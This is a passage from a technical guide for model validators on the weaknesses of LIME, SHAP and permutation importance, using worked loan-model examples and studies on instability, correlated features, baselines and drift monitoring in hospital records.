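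A validator who uses LIME has to explain several cases. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME, which selects a small set of cases whose explanations cover as many important features as possible. The procedure needs features that mean the same thing in every case, and the team left its use on images for later work.

### Correlated features

LIME samples each feature separately, so the copies don't preserve correlations between features in the training data, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out. In the loan example, a quarter of the copies have both missed payments and low debt, but only 5% of the applicants do. LIME would make the same copies if half the applicants still had missed payments and half still had low debt, but none had both. Like a partial dependence plot, it therefore cannot show whether the fault affects anyone.

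The weights do not solve this problem, because they measure how close a copy is to the applicant, not whether anyone like that copy exists. With a very narrow kernel, the coefficient for debt comes entirely from comparing the applicant with the rare group.

*Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, by Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, describes two variants of LIME that try to make realistic copies. ALIME uses a neural network that has learned what the data look like, and CA-LIME uses causal relationships between the features. Both reportedly match the model better than standard LIME. However, realistic copies have a drawback when features are almost perfectly correlated. If missed payments and high debt always occurred together, they would also do so in every realistic copy, and the linear fit could not separate their effects.

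### Instability from random sampling

LIME's coefficients vary between runs because each run makes new random copies, but Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. In the loan example with equal weights, the coefficient for debt would usually be within about 4 points of −20 with 100 copies, and within about 0.6 points with 5,000. Using more copies therefore reduces this kind of instability, though narrow kernels and many features can require a very large number of them.

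In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed two measures of how stable LIME's explanations are across repeated runs, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index measures how consistently the runs select the same features. The Coefficients Stability Index measures how often the confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap between runs. They tested both on a 20-feature model of loan defaults, using data from several Italian lenders. For one applicant, they ran LIME ten times and kept seven features each time. The runs agreed well under one group of settings but gave inconsistent explanations when the kernel width and penalty were poorly chosen.

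They also found that LIME failed on a version of the model with 100 features. It gave almost all the features similar, small coefficients. With so many features, every copy is about equally far from the original, so weighting the copies by distance no longer singles out the nearby ones.

Several measurements from 2026 show how much reruns differ in practice:

- Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people, with five LIME runs of 5,000 copies each. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, where 1 means the same order of features. For KernelSHAP, a general-purpose form of SHAP, it was 0.997. The top three features typically stayed the same with both methods.
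- Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times on 50 cases from each of four data sets. They counted how many features at the top of the ranking had clearly separate scores. For random forests, LIME did at least as well as SHAP in 36% of cases on heart-disease data, 16% on mobile-phone data and none on the other two sets.
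- *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten runs on each of 100 images, with the superpixels held fixed. Agreement on the order of the top ten superpixels averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two variants that fill in the removed patches instead of greying them out scored 0.852 and 0.723.

These results suggest that LIME is more stable than its reputation, at least with enough copies and not too many features. A validator can usually expect the same main features on a rerun, but can't rely on their exact order. SHAP was more stable than LIME in both comparisons on tabular data, but this depends on the settings and the data. Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP's top feature often changed between runs on a large credit data set.

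Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene also describe ways to reduce sampling noise. S-LIME keeps adding copies until a statistical test indicates that the explanation is stable, which takes more computing time. GLIME draws its copies close to the input from the start, and its results hardly change between runs. DLIME replaces the random copies with a cluster of real training rows, so its results vary much less between runs. However, Visani and colleagues warn that DLIME may approximate the model badly where there are few training rows.

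### Instability from the kernel width

Rerunning LIME at the same kernel width does not show how much the width matters. In the loan example, the runs at any one width would agree closely, but the coefficient for debt could be anywhere from −20 to −40 depending on the width.

Changing the kernel width can also change a coefficient's sign, as Garreau and von Luxburg found for one feature when they explained a model trained on wine data. They recommend fairly wide kernels and consider the default width satisfactory. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), had already advised against attaching much importance to the size of the coefficients.

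In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) found that a wider kernel makes the coefficients more stable but worsens the fit. They measured fit by R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the linear model reproduces. A straight line fits a short stretch of a curve better than a long one, but points that are close together determine the line's slope less precisely. The analyst sets a target R², and OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that reaches it.

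OptiLIME was tested with a target of 0.9 on a model that predicted the risk of death from US health-survey data. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. The explanation for the younger person needed a narrower kernel and was less stable, probably because the model was less linear there. OptiLIME replaces an arbitrary kernel width with a stated target but cannot guarantee both a close fit and a stable explanation.

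A target for R² may not determine which kernel width to use either. In the loan example, R² is above 0.9 at every kernel width, so a target of 0.9 would not rule out any of the coefficients in the table.

### Instability from bins and superpixels

The way LIME divides up the input can determine whether a feature appears in the explanation at all. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that a feature's coefficient in LIME equals its weight in the model multiplied by

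(average value in the input's own bin) − (average of the other bins' average values)

Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input has the value 1. With four bins, the input's bin runs from 0 to 5 and averages 2.5. The other bins average −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, or about −0.8 overall, so the multiplier, which is the difference between the two averages, is about 3.3. With five bins, the input's bin runs from −2 to 2 and averages 0. The other four bins also average 0 overall, so the multiplier is 0 and the feature disappears from the explanation, however much the model relies on it.

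Superpixels have a similar effect on images. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort scanned documents into 16 categories and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared superpixels from two standard algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with segmentations designed for documents.

| Division of the page | Rank correlation between reruns | R² of the linear fit |
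|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Boxes around pieces of text | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Grid of 4 × 4 cells | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes plus a grid of 30 × 10 cells | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Part of the difference probably comes from the number of patches, since LIME can estimate 16 coefficients more precisely than several hundred from the same number of copies. The shape of the patches also affected what the explanations revealed. The documents carry identification codes, which are a known shortcut in this data set. Explanations with text boxes exposed the network's use of the codes, while those with superpixels often obscured it. Superpixels suit snow much better because it forms large patches of similar colour, which is another reason the husky experiment was easy.

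### Instability from small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how far an explanation moves when the input changes slightly. For an input x with explanation e(x), their measure is

the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ close to x

They trained random forests on several standard data sets, sampled 200 test points from each and searched near each point for the change that affected the explanation most. In a separate two-feature example, LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear classifier, but for a neural network their explanations differed considerably between neighbouring points. On images of handwritten digits, slight noise barely changed the predicted probability but sometimes changed the explanation a lot. LIME was the most sensitive of the methods they compared, which they attribute to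 its use of superpixels. *SAFARI* (2022) adds that noise in the pixels can change the superpixels, so LIME may be working with different patches before it makes any copies.

Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis offers a reason why LIME's explanations of tabular data can change abruptly. Apart from sampling noise, LIME gives the same explanation to any two rows whose features all fall in the same bins. If one feature crosses the edge of a bin, the explanation can jump even where the model is smooth, so these jumps are not faithful to the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that a version of LIME without bins has no such jumps when the model's slope is limited. Halving the spread of the perturbed copies around the input weakens this guarantee by doubling the rate at which the explanation may change.

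Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure does not separate the effect of the changed input from ordinary differences between runs, so sampling noise may account for part of LIME's poor result. Patel tested six ways of rounding each person's age to the middle of a wide or narrow age band before giving it to the model. Only two of them typically changed LIME's coefficient for age by more than rerunning LIME on the unaltered data did. Patel recommends measuring the differences between reruns first and comparing any other change with them.

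Searching for the worst nearby input is also a severe test. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) instead adds small random errors of the kind found in business records, such as an income that is off by a few per cent. The effect of such errors seems closer to what a bank's validator needs to know.

### How well the linear model fits

Patel's LIME explanations agreed well between reruns, but their median R² was only about 0.55. For a typical person, the linear model therefore reproduced about half of the variation in the forest's predictions. R² was below 0.5 for about a fifth of the explanations. LIME can report R² along with the coefficients, and a validator should ask for it.

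Replacing the linear model with a more flexible one improves the fit. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene used decision trees and random forests to explain four models that detect attacks on computer networks, and in some settings R² was close to 1. They report that the explanations also became more stable. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) instead finds that linear explanations are very stable but too simple, while more flexible ones may fit better but vary more between runs.

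For the faulty loan model, a decision tree with three leaves would reproduce every prediction exactly, including the 90% risk for people with missed payments and low debt. Few real models are that simple, and a tree that closely fits a more complex model may have too many branches to read. A random forest used as an explanation would itself need to be explained.

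## SHAP and the operating-room records with swapped labels

SHAP can explain a model's errors as well as its predictions. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues used it this way in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019; journal version 2020) to look for faults in a model that predicts how long a patient will spend in the operating room. Hospitals could use such predictions to schedule operations.

The records covered about 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals between 2012 and 2016. They had 2,185 features, including diagnosis codes, the type of procedure and the room. The researchers trained a model of 530 boosted decision trees on the first year of data, then ran it on the next three years as if the hospitals were using it. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate the coding changes that happen when engineers alter a data system.

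The usual way to monitor a model is to plot its average error over time. The error rose after the training period, as expected, and then had a few short spikes that looked like random variation. The swap wasn't visible in this plot because only a small share of procedures took place in the two rooms. The SHAP plot for room 6 changed clearly when the labels were swapped. The room 6 feature had reduced the model's error before the swap, and it increased the error afterwards.

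Like the husky experiment, this test used a planted fault, and the researchers knew which of the 2,185 features to look at. Two accidental faults are better evidence. In one, the error for the general anaesthesia feature spiked soon after the training period. The team traced the spike to one hospital, where a link in the record system had temporarily broken and left the type of anaesthesia blank. Data cleaning had missed this.

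The other problem involved atrial fibrillation ablation, a procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The feature for this procedure reduced the model's error at first, but became less useful over time and eventually increased the error. New catheters and specialised staff had made the procedure faster than in the training year. A comparison of early and late ablations gave a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which would be convincing even after correcting for 2,185 features.

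### How SHAP explains an error

A model's loss measures how wrong a prediction is, here as the squared difference between the predicted and actual duration. The monitoring plots divide the loss, instead of the prediction, among the features, so a negative value means that a feature made the prediction more accurate.

Suppose a model predicts 160 minutes for room 6 and 100 minutes for any other room, and one procedure in ten takes place in room 6. If a procedure in room 6 lasts 160 minutes, the loss, measured as squared error, is 0. If the room were unknown, SHAP would fill it in from other records. Nine times in ten the prediction would be 100 minutes and the loss 60² = 3,600, so the average loss would be 3,240. Knowing the room lowers the loss from 3,240 to 0, so the room feature gets a SHAP value of −3,240.

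After the swap, a procedure labelled "room 6" takes place in room 13 and lasts 100 minutes. The loss is 3,600 with the label and would average 360 without it, so the room feature gets a SHAP value of +3,240.

Explaining the loss can also show what a model relies on. In the hospital model, the time of day was most useful just after 7:30 and 8:30 a.m., when the hospitals scheduled long elective operations. The model was using the start time to recognise these operations, which works only while the schedule stays the same.

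### Running the check before a model goes into use

A validator can run this check on historical data if the held-out records come from a later period than the training records:

1. Train the model on the earlier records and set aside the later ones, whose outcomes are already known.
2. Calculate the SHAP values of the loss for each later record, using training records to fill in unknown features.
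3. Average each feature's values over batches of, say, 1,000 records and plot them by date.
4. Flag any feature whose values jump or rise from below zero to above it. The threshold has to be strict, because at the usual 5% level about 109 of 2,185 features would look significant by chance.
5. Trace each flagged feature back to the system that records it.
6. Swap two labels on purpose in a copy of the data, to see whether the check would catch an error of that size.

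A random held-out sample is less suitable because any coding change would affect the training data too. The check also requires outcomes, which can take years to be known for loans.

This check would miss a shortcut that works throughout the records, because the shortcut would reduce the loss throughout. It would not have exposed the asthma shortcut in the pneumonia data, for example. Simpler methods might also find some of the same faults. A table of average error by room would probably have revealed the swap, but Lundberg and colleagues point out that monitoring how often each room appears would miss it if both rooms were equally busy.

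### The Shapley formula

SHAP is based on a 1953 proposal by Lloyd Shapley for dividing a group's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the gap between the prediction and the baseline. A coalition S is a set of features whose values are known, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when only those values are known.

To calculate the attributions, add the features one at a time, record how much v changes as each one joins, and average these changes over every possible order. For feature i, this gives

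φᵢ = sum over every S without i of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where M is the number of features and |S| is the number in the coalition. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orders, and each counts for half.

Lundberg and colleagues list three properties that only Shapley values satisfy together:

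- Local accuracy: the baseline and the attributions add up to the prediction.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, its attribution does not fall.
- Missingness: a feature that never changes v gets an attribution of zero.

An older method for trees adds features only in the order the tree uses them. It violates consistency, so a feature's score can fall when the model starts to rely on it more.

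All three properties depend on how v is defined. Each definition of v(S) produces a unique set of Shapley values, so the mathematics cannot determine how to average over the unknown features.

### The two loan models

Both loan models give a 50% risk to an applicant with missed payments and high debt. Marginal SHAP fills in an unknown feature with values from all applicants, while conditional SHAP uses only applicants who share the known value. The numbers below are percentages or percentage points.

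| | Plain model, marginal | Plain model, conditional | Faulty model, marginal | Faulty model, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(nothing known) | 30 | 30 | 32 | 32 |
| v(missed payments) | 50 | 50 | 70 | 54 |
| v(high debt) | 30 | 46 | 30 | 46 |
| v(both) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Attribution of missed payments** | 20 | 12 | 29 | 13 |
| **Attribution of high debt** | 0 | 8 | −11 | 5 |

In the third column, if missed payments come first, v goes from 32 to 70 and then to 50. If high debt comes first, v goes from 32 to 30 and then to 50. Missed payments add 38 in the first order and 20 in the second, an average of 29. High debt adds −20 and −2, an average of −11.

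The plain model ignores debt, but conditional SHAP gives it 8 points. Someone who knows only that an applicant has high debt should expect a prediction of 46% instead of 30%, because 90% of such applicants have missed payments.

The same association changes the sign of debt's SHAP value in the faulty model. Once the missed payments are known, high debt lowers the prediction by 20 points in marginal SHAP and by 4 in conditional SHAP. If debt is considered first, it lowers the prediction by 2 points in marginal SHAP but raises it by 14 in conditional SHAP, because high debt is a sign of missed payments. Averaging over the two orders gives debt a value of −11 in marginal SHAP and +5 in conditional SHAP.

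A credit officer would question an attribution of −11 for high debt, but probably not one of 5. The fault is easier to see in the applicants it affects, who have missed payments and low debt. For them, marginal SHAP assigns low debt 19 points in the faulty model and conditional SHAP assigns it 11, so both show that low debt raises the predicted risk. In the plain model, the values would be 0 and −8.

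Like a partial dependence plot, marginal SHAP can raise a false alarm. If half of the applicants had both problems and the other half had neither, marginal SHAP would still give high debt −10 for an applicant with both, whereas conditional SHAP would give 10 points to each feature.

### KernelSHAP

The number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature, from 1,024 for ten features to more than a million for 20. KernelSHAP, which works for any model, usually samples the coalitions:

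1. Choose a set of coalitions.
2. For each coalition, keep the known values, fill in the rest from a set of background rows, run the model and average its predictions.
3. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts these averages from ones (known) and zeros (unknown). The coefficients are the attributions.

This resembles LIME, but the analyst does not choose a kernel width. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values:

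weight(S) = (M − 1) / [(number of coalitions of size |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)]

Coalitions with very few or nearly all of the features get the largest weights. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the regression must match the baseline and the prediction exactly.

In the faulty loan model, knowing only the missed payments raises the marginal average by 38 points, and knowing only the high debt lowers it by 2. These changes add up to 36 points, but the prediction is only 18 points above the baseline. The two coalitions have equal weight, so the regression subtracts half of the 18-point excess from each feature's change, leaving 29 for missed payments and −11 for high debt.

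KernelSHAP is slow because it runs the model for every combination of coalition and background row. With 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows, one explanation can take 102,400 predictions. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU to explain 9,000 credit records this way.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for decision-tree models. It sends all the coalitions down a tree together and tracks what share of them reaches each leaf. At each split, a coalition follows the applicant's branch if the feature is known, and otherwise divides between the branches in proportion to the training rows in each. TreeSHAP counts coalitions of different sizes separately because the Shapley formula weights them differently.

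Lundberg and colleagues show that TreeSHAP's computing time grows at most in proportion to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. A direct calculation would take time proportional to T × L × M × 2ᴹ, where M is the number of features. The hospital model had 2,185 features but a maximum depth of 10, so the direct calculation was impossible and TreeSHAP was practical.

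The version of TreeSHAP that weights branches by their share of training rows only approximates conditional SHAP. Suppose the faulty loan model is a tree that splits first on missed payments and then, for applicants who have them, on debt. For the applicant with both problems, this version assigns 21 points to missed payments and −3 to high debt. These values match neither column of the table.

Another version, Independent TreeSHAP, fills in unknown features from background rows and gives the marginal values of 29 and −11. Explaining the loss requires this version, and Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background rows in their experiments. Janzing and colleagues mention that the SHAP software's tree explainer was later changed to match their preference for marginal values. Two analysts who report "TreeSHAP values" may have calculated different things, so a validation report should state the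 version and the background data.

### The dispute over marginal and conditional SHAP

In the original 2017 SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee defined the values conditionally and used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the correct definition. In their view, a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the features in the real world, so an analyst should measure an input's effect by setting it to a value without changing the others.

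In Janzing and colleagues' main example, as in the plain loan model, conditional SHAP gives credit to a feature the model ignores. They therefore consider it a mistake to "improve" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional averages.

Sundararajan and Najmi had made the same objection. Conditional SHAP violates their "dummy" axiom, which Chen and colleagues describe as requiring an attribution of zero for any feature that never affects the model's output.

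Sundararajan and Najmi also found a problem that affects both versions. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each of which is either 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second is 2 in 10%. When both are 2, both versions attribute 0.1 to the first feature and 0.9 to the second, although the model treats them identically. Janzing and colleagues find this reasonable, because the rarer value does more to explain why the output is above average.

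Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they argued that marginal SHAP evaluates the model at points with no data, which produces implausibly large attributions when features are highly correlated. In the faulty loan model, for example, the marginal average gives the rare 90% prediction too much weight, as partial dependence does.

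Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for most cases where the aim is to explain the model itself, but they also describe a use for conditional values in validation. A lender may leave out a sensitive feature, but the model may still depend on it indirectly through correlated features. Conditional SHAP can reveal this by giving the omitted feature an attribution, although Chen and colleagues note that a correlation analysis can also find these correlated features. They report that Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead see the choice between marginal and conditional values as an irreconcilable problem for Shapley-based attributions.

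That conclusion seems too strong for a validator who knows which question they are asking. Marginal SHAP is better for finding out whether a model uses a feature, because it never credits a feature the model ignores. Aas and colleagues' objection still applies, so the validator should also count how many real records resemble the altered ones behind a surprising attribution. In the loan example, the count would confirm that the negative value for high debt reflects a fault that affects real people.

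### What conditional SHAP costs

Marginal SHAP needs only the model and some background rows. Conditional SHAP also needs an estimate, for every coalition, of how the unknown features depend on the known ones. Salih (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity*, reviews several ways to make this estimate. Aas and colleagues assumed a normal distribution, used a more flexible version of it, or relied on the observed data. Their methods handled only continuous features, but a later method used decision trees to also handle categorical features. Salih warns that the explanations depend heavily on the quality of these estimates, which are difficult to make when there are many features.

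Even for a linear model, conditional attributions take much more computation than marginal ones. The marginal attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean. Chen and colleagues derived a method for the conditional values that assumes normally distributed features, but its computing time grows in proportion to M³ × 2ᴹ, where M is the number of features. Most of the computation is needed only once for all the explanations, and sampling can shorten it. In their simulations, the estimates needed more samples when the features were more strongly correlated.

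El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026), in *Corr-SHAP*, try to reduce the computation by assuming a normal distribution and sampling fewer coalitions of highly correlated features, then correcting for the uneven sampling. By default, they replace unknown features with their expected values, which gives the correct average prediction for a linear model but not generally for boosted trees, the type they tested. They report values that closely match KernelSHAP's and vary less. The match is weak evidence of accuracy, because marginal and conditional values should differ when features are correlated.

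### The choice of baseline data

An attribution always compares a prediction with a baseline, so changing the background rows changes the question. For the applicant with missed payments and high debt, the faulty model's marginal attributions are:

| Background rows | Baseline | Missed payments | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 32 | 29 | −11 |
| Approved applicants | 10 | 58 | −18 |
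| Rejected applicants | 54 | 0 | −4 |

The attribution for missed payments is zero in the last row because every rejected applicant has missed payments. Missed payments are the reason for this applicant's rejection, but they cannot explain why the applicant's risk differs from that of other rejected applicants.

These baselines are all valid, but they suit different purposes. Approved applicants are a natural comparison for a rejected applicant who wants to know why the bank turned them down, while the full set of applicants suits a general check of the model. A validator should choose the baseline before looking at the attributions, because otherwise a developer could pick the one that makes an awkward feature look unimportant.

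### Noise between reruns

Some of the noise in KernelSHAP comes from the random choice of background rows. In the faulty loan model, the marginal attribution for high debt would usually be between −13.4 and −8.6 with 100 background rows, and between −11.6 and −10.4 with 1,600. Missed payments would still rank first because their attribution is much larger.

Hwang and colleagues tested larger background samples on the credit data where the top feature had often changed. For a neural network, the set of the three highest-ranked features differed between runs in 49% of comparisons when each run used 100 background rows, and in 19% when each used 1,600. On a small diabetes data set, using all the training rows nearly eliminated the disagreement.

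More features can make the problem worse. On heart-rhythm data with 278 features, the top three differed in about 80% of comparisons, although those runs also sampled only a small fraction of the coalitions. The problem also affects conditional SHAP. On the diabetes data, its top feature differed in 5–6% of comparisons, compared with 7–9% for marginal SHAP.

A confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. One German loan applicant had a predicted 94% chance of being a bad risk, but over five runs, the number of existing credits ranked from second to eleventh. No feature was in the top three more than three times. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the range of values and ranks over several runs instead of a single explanation.

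TreeSHAP avoids this noise if the background rows stay the same. For other models, a validator can rerun a few explanations first to see whether the ranking is stable enough to use.

### What a global ranking hides

A global ranking of features by the average size of their attributions ignores whether those attributions are positive or negative. For the faulty loan model, marginal SHAP gives missed payments an average size of 30 points and debt an average size of 10. A credit officer would find this ranking sensible, because it doesn't show that the model treats high debt as favorable.

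A ranking can also hide large effects on a few people. In a model of death risk that Lundberg and colleagues trained on US health-survey data, blood protein had a low average attribution, but high values greatly increased the predicted risk for some people. They recommend a summary plot with a dot for each person, placed by attribution and coloured by the feature's value. In the faulty loan model, the dots for low debt would be at 9 and 19 and those for high debt at −1 and −11. This would make the fault obvious, and the dots at 19 would represent the mistreated applicants.

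*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the top-ranked feature may have no overall direction. Its example is a model whose output is a weighted sum of x₁² and x₂, where x₁ is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the weight on x₁² is large enough, x₁ ranks higher, but a straight line fitted to its effect is flat because the output rises as x₁ moves away from zero in either direction.

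Their remedy is to fit a linear regression to the model's outputs, using the top-ranked features, and to report each coefficient with its uncertainty and the overall fit. For the faulty loan model, the coefficients would be 60 points for missed payments and −20 for high debt, so the table would show the wrong direction. For a U-shaped effect, the coefficient would be close to zero, and readers could tell from the poor fit not to rely on it.

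### High scores for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that Shapley values can mislead even when calculated exactly. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. They found cases where a relevant feature scored zero and an irrelevant one did not. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes/no features from four up, there are models in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score.

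Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The prediction to explain is in the top row. Feature 1 alone guarantees it, because the output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, regardless of feature 2. But if all four rows are equally common, feature 1 gets a SHAP value of 0 and feature 2 gets 0.25.

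The average output is 0.75. Knowing feature 1 first raises it to 1, a change of 0.25. Knowing feature 2 first raises it to 1.25, and adding feature 1 then lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. The two changes for feature 1 cancel out, so its SHAP value is zero. The exact zero depends on how common each row is, but if the features are independent and each takes both of its values, feature 2 always gets some credit.

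Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge a possible reply to earlier criticisms of this kind, that some explanation methods aim to rank features by importance rather than to find a set of features that guarantees the prediction. SHAP explains why an output differs from the average, and feature 2 does affect that average. This defence holds for the definition of SHAP, but many readers will take a value of zero to mean that the model did not use the feature, which is false in this example.

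Whether a feature is relevant also depends on which output the validator wants to explain. In the faulty loan model, missed payments alone guarantee rejection but not a risk of exactly 50%, so high debt is irrelevant to the decision but relevant to the score. The marginal attribution of −11 for high debt explains the score and is the clue that could lead a validator to the fault.

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but basing v(S) on whether the known features guarantee the prediction. For example, if v(S) is 1 when they do and 0 when they don't, feature 1 gets the full score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. However, checking for a guarantee means considering every possible input, which is difficult for complex models. An easier precaution is to change a feature directly before concluding from a SHAP value of zero that the model ignores it. In the example, changing feature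 1 from 1 to 0 moves the output from 1 to 1.5.

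## Correlated features in a simulated data set with a known answer

The loan models have only two features, so anyone can check an explanation of them by hand, but larger models need a different kind of check. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino generated artificial data from a known formula and tested whether explanation methods recovered it. They work at the Bank of England and published the experiment on its staff blog in June 2026, but the views are their own.

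Cickovic and Serafino created two data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the weights gave the true order of importance. The features were independent in one data set and correlated in the other. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median size of about 0.20, but a few pairs were more strongly correlated. They consider this pattern typical of credit and economic data.

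They trained four models on each data set: a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted tree model and a neural network. They ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, then compared the top ten with the true order using rank correlation, which is negative when the two orders tend to be reversed. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

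All four methods scored close to 1 when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, the median scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs scored below zero. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and features with little or no weight took the top places.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one feature is scrambled:

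1. Measure the model's error on a data set.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the rows and leave the other features alone.
3. Measure the error again. The increase is the feature's importance.
4. Repeat with several shuffles, average the results and move on to the next feature.

For the two loan models, using the average squared error, the results are:

| | Plain model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
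| Error before shuffling | 0.170 | 0.178 |
| Importance of missed payments | 0.080 | 0.184 |
| Importance of high debt | 0 | 0.032 |

The score for debt in the faulty model is misleading because it suggests that debt helps the model predict, when the plain model doesn't use debt and is more accurate. Shuffling, like a partial dependence plot, gives too much weight to the rare applicants with missed payments and low debt, for whom the faulty model wrongly predicts a 90% risk. The score also doesn't show that high debt lowers the predicted risk, and neither would a global SHAP ranking.

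### What the low scores measure

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that correlation makes it harder to identify which features drive a model's behaviour. But they compared the rankings with the formula that generated the data, not with what each fitted model had learned. A low score can therefore mean either that the explanation misdescribed the model or that it correctly described a model that differs from the formula.

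Suppose the true formula is 3x₁ + 2x₂, where the two features have the same scale and a correlation of 0.99. A model that has learned x₁ + 4x₂ makes almost the same predictions, and the difference amounts to about 0.3% of the variance in the true values. Because the experiment scores explanations against the true formula, a faithful explanation of this model, which ranks x₂ first, would get a bad score, while an incorrect one that ranks x₁ first would get a perfect score.

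Linear regression makes the two causes easy to separate. The slope of a partial dependence plot is the feature's weight, the average size of a marginal SHAP value is proportional to the weight, and permutation importance is about 2 × weight² × the feature's variance. None of these depends on the correlations between features. If the features have similar distributions and scales, all three methods rank them by the size of their fitted weights, and any disagreement with the true formula must come from the weights.

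The experiment is good evidence that a ranking from one fitted model is a poor guide to what generated the outcome, even with 50,000 rows, but weak evidence that the methods misdescribe models. It also can't show that correlations of 0.20 are enough to make rankings unreliable, because the few more strongly correlated pairs may cause much of the problem.

To test an explanation method, a validator can skip training a model and apply the method to the formula itself, using the correlated data as input, so that any error comes from the method. For a real model, Cickovic and Serafino suggest examining how its outputs change under structured "what if" variations of the inputs, which tests the model directly.

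### Why boosted trees favour one correlated feature

If 3x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ + 4x₂ predict almost equally well, which one a training run produces can depend on chance. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how this happens in boosted trees, where each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

Suppose the perimeter and the area of cell nuclei predict cancer about equally well. The first tree splits on perimeter because of a tiny difference in the rows it samples. That split captures only part of the signal the two features share. Perimeter still has some signal left, but area can now add little that perimeter doesn't already provide, so later trees tend to split on perimeter again. With another random seed, area might have gained the same advantage, which would change the SHAP ranking but hardly affect the predictions.

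Under simplifying assumptions, the first feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation. This ratio is 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9. The effect is much smaller in real models. In simulations with the same correlation, the favoured feature had about 2.0 times as many splits as the others in its group when each tree had one split, and 1.3 times as many when the trees were three levels deep.

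To test the mechanism, Caraker and colleagues simulated data with 50 features in ten correlated groups. They ran each method 50 times on newly drawn data and measured the average rank correlation between the SHAP rankings.

| Correlation within groups | Best of 30 models | One model with about 15,000 trees | Average over 30 retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 |
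| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 |

The very long model was the least stable whether or not the features were correlated. It was less stable than the best single model by 0.017 with no correlation and by 0.020 with a correlation of 0.9. First-mover bias acts only on correlated features, so most of the gap must have another cause. The long model also predicted less accurately. Caraker and colleagues regard its instability as strong evidence that building trees in sequence causes the problem, but the better evidence is that both kinds of single model became less stable as the correlation rose, while the averages did not.

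The differences in the table are small, but they can be large in real data. On a breast cancer data set with 21 pairs of features correlated above 0.9, the stability of the best single model was only 0.376, and averaging over retrained models raised it to 0.862. On California house prices, where the correlations are weaker, averaging raised it from 0.969 to 0.977.

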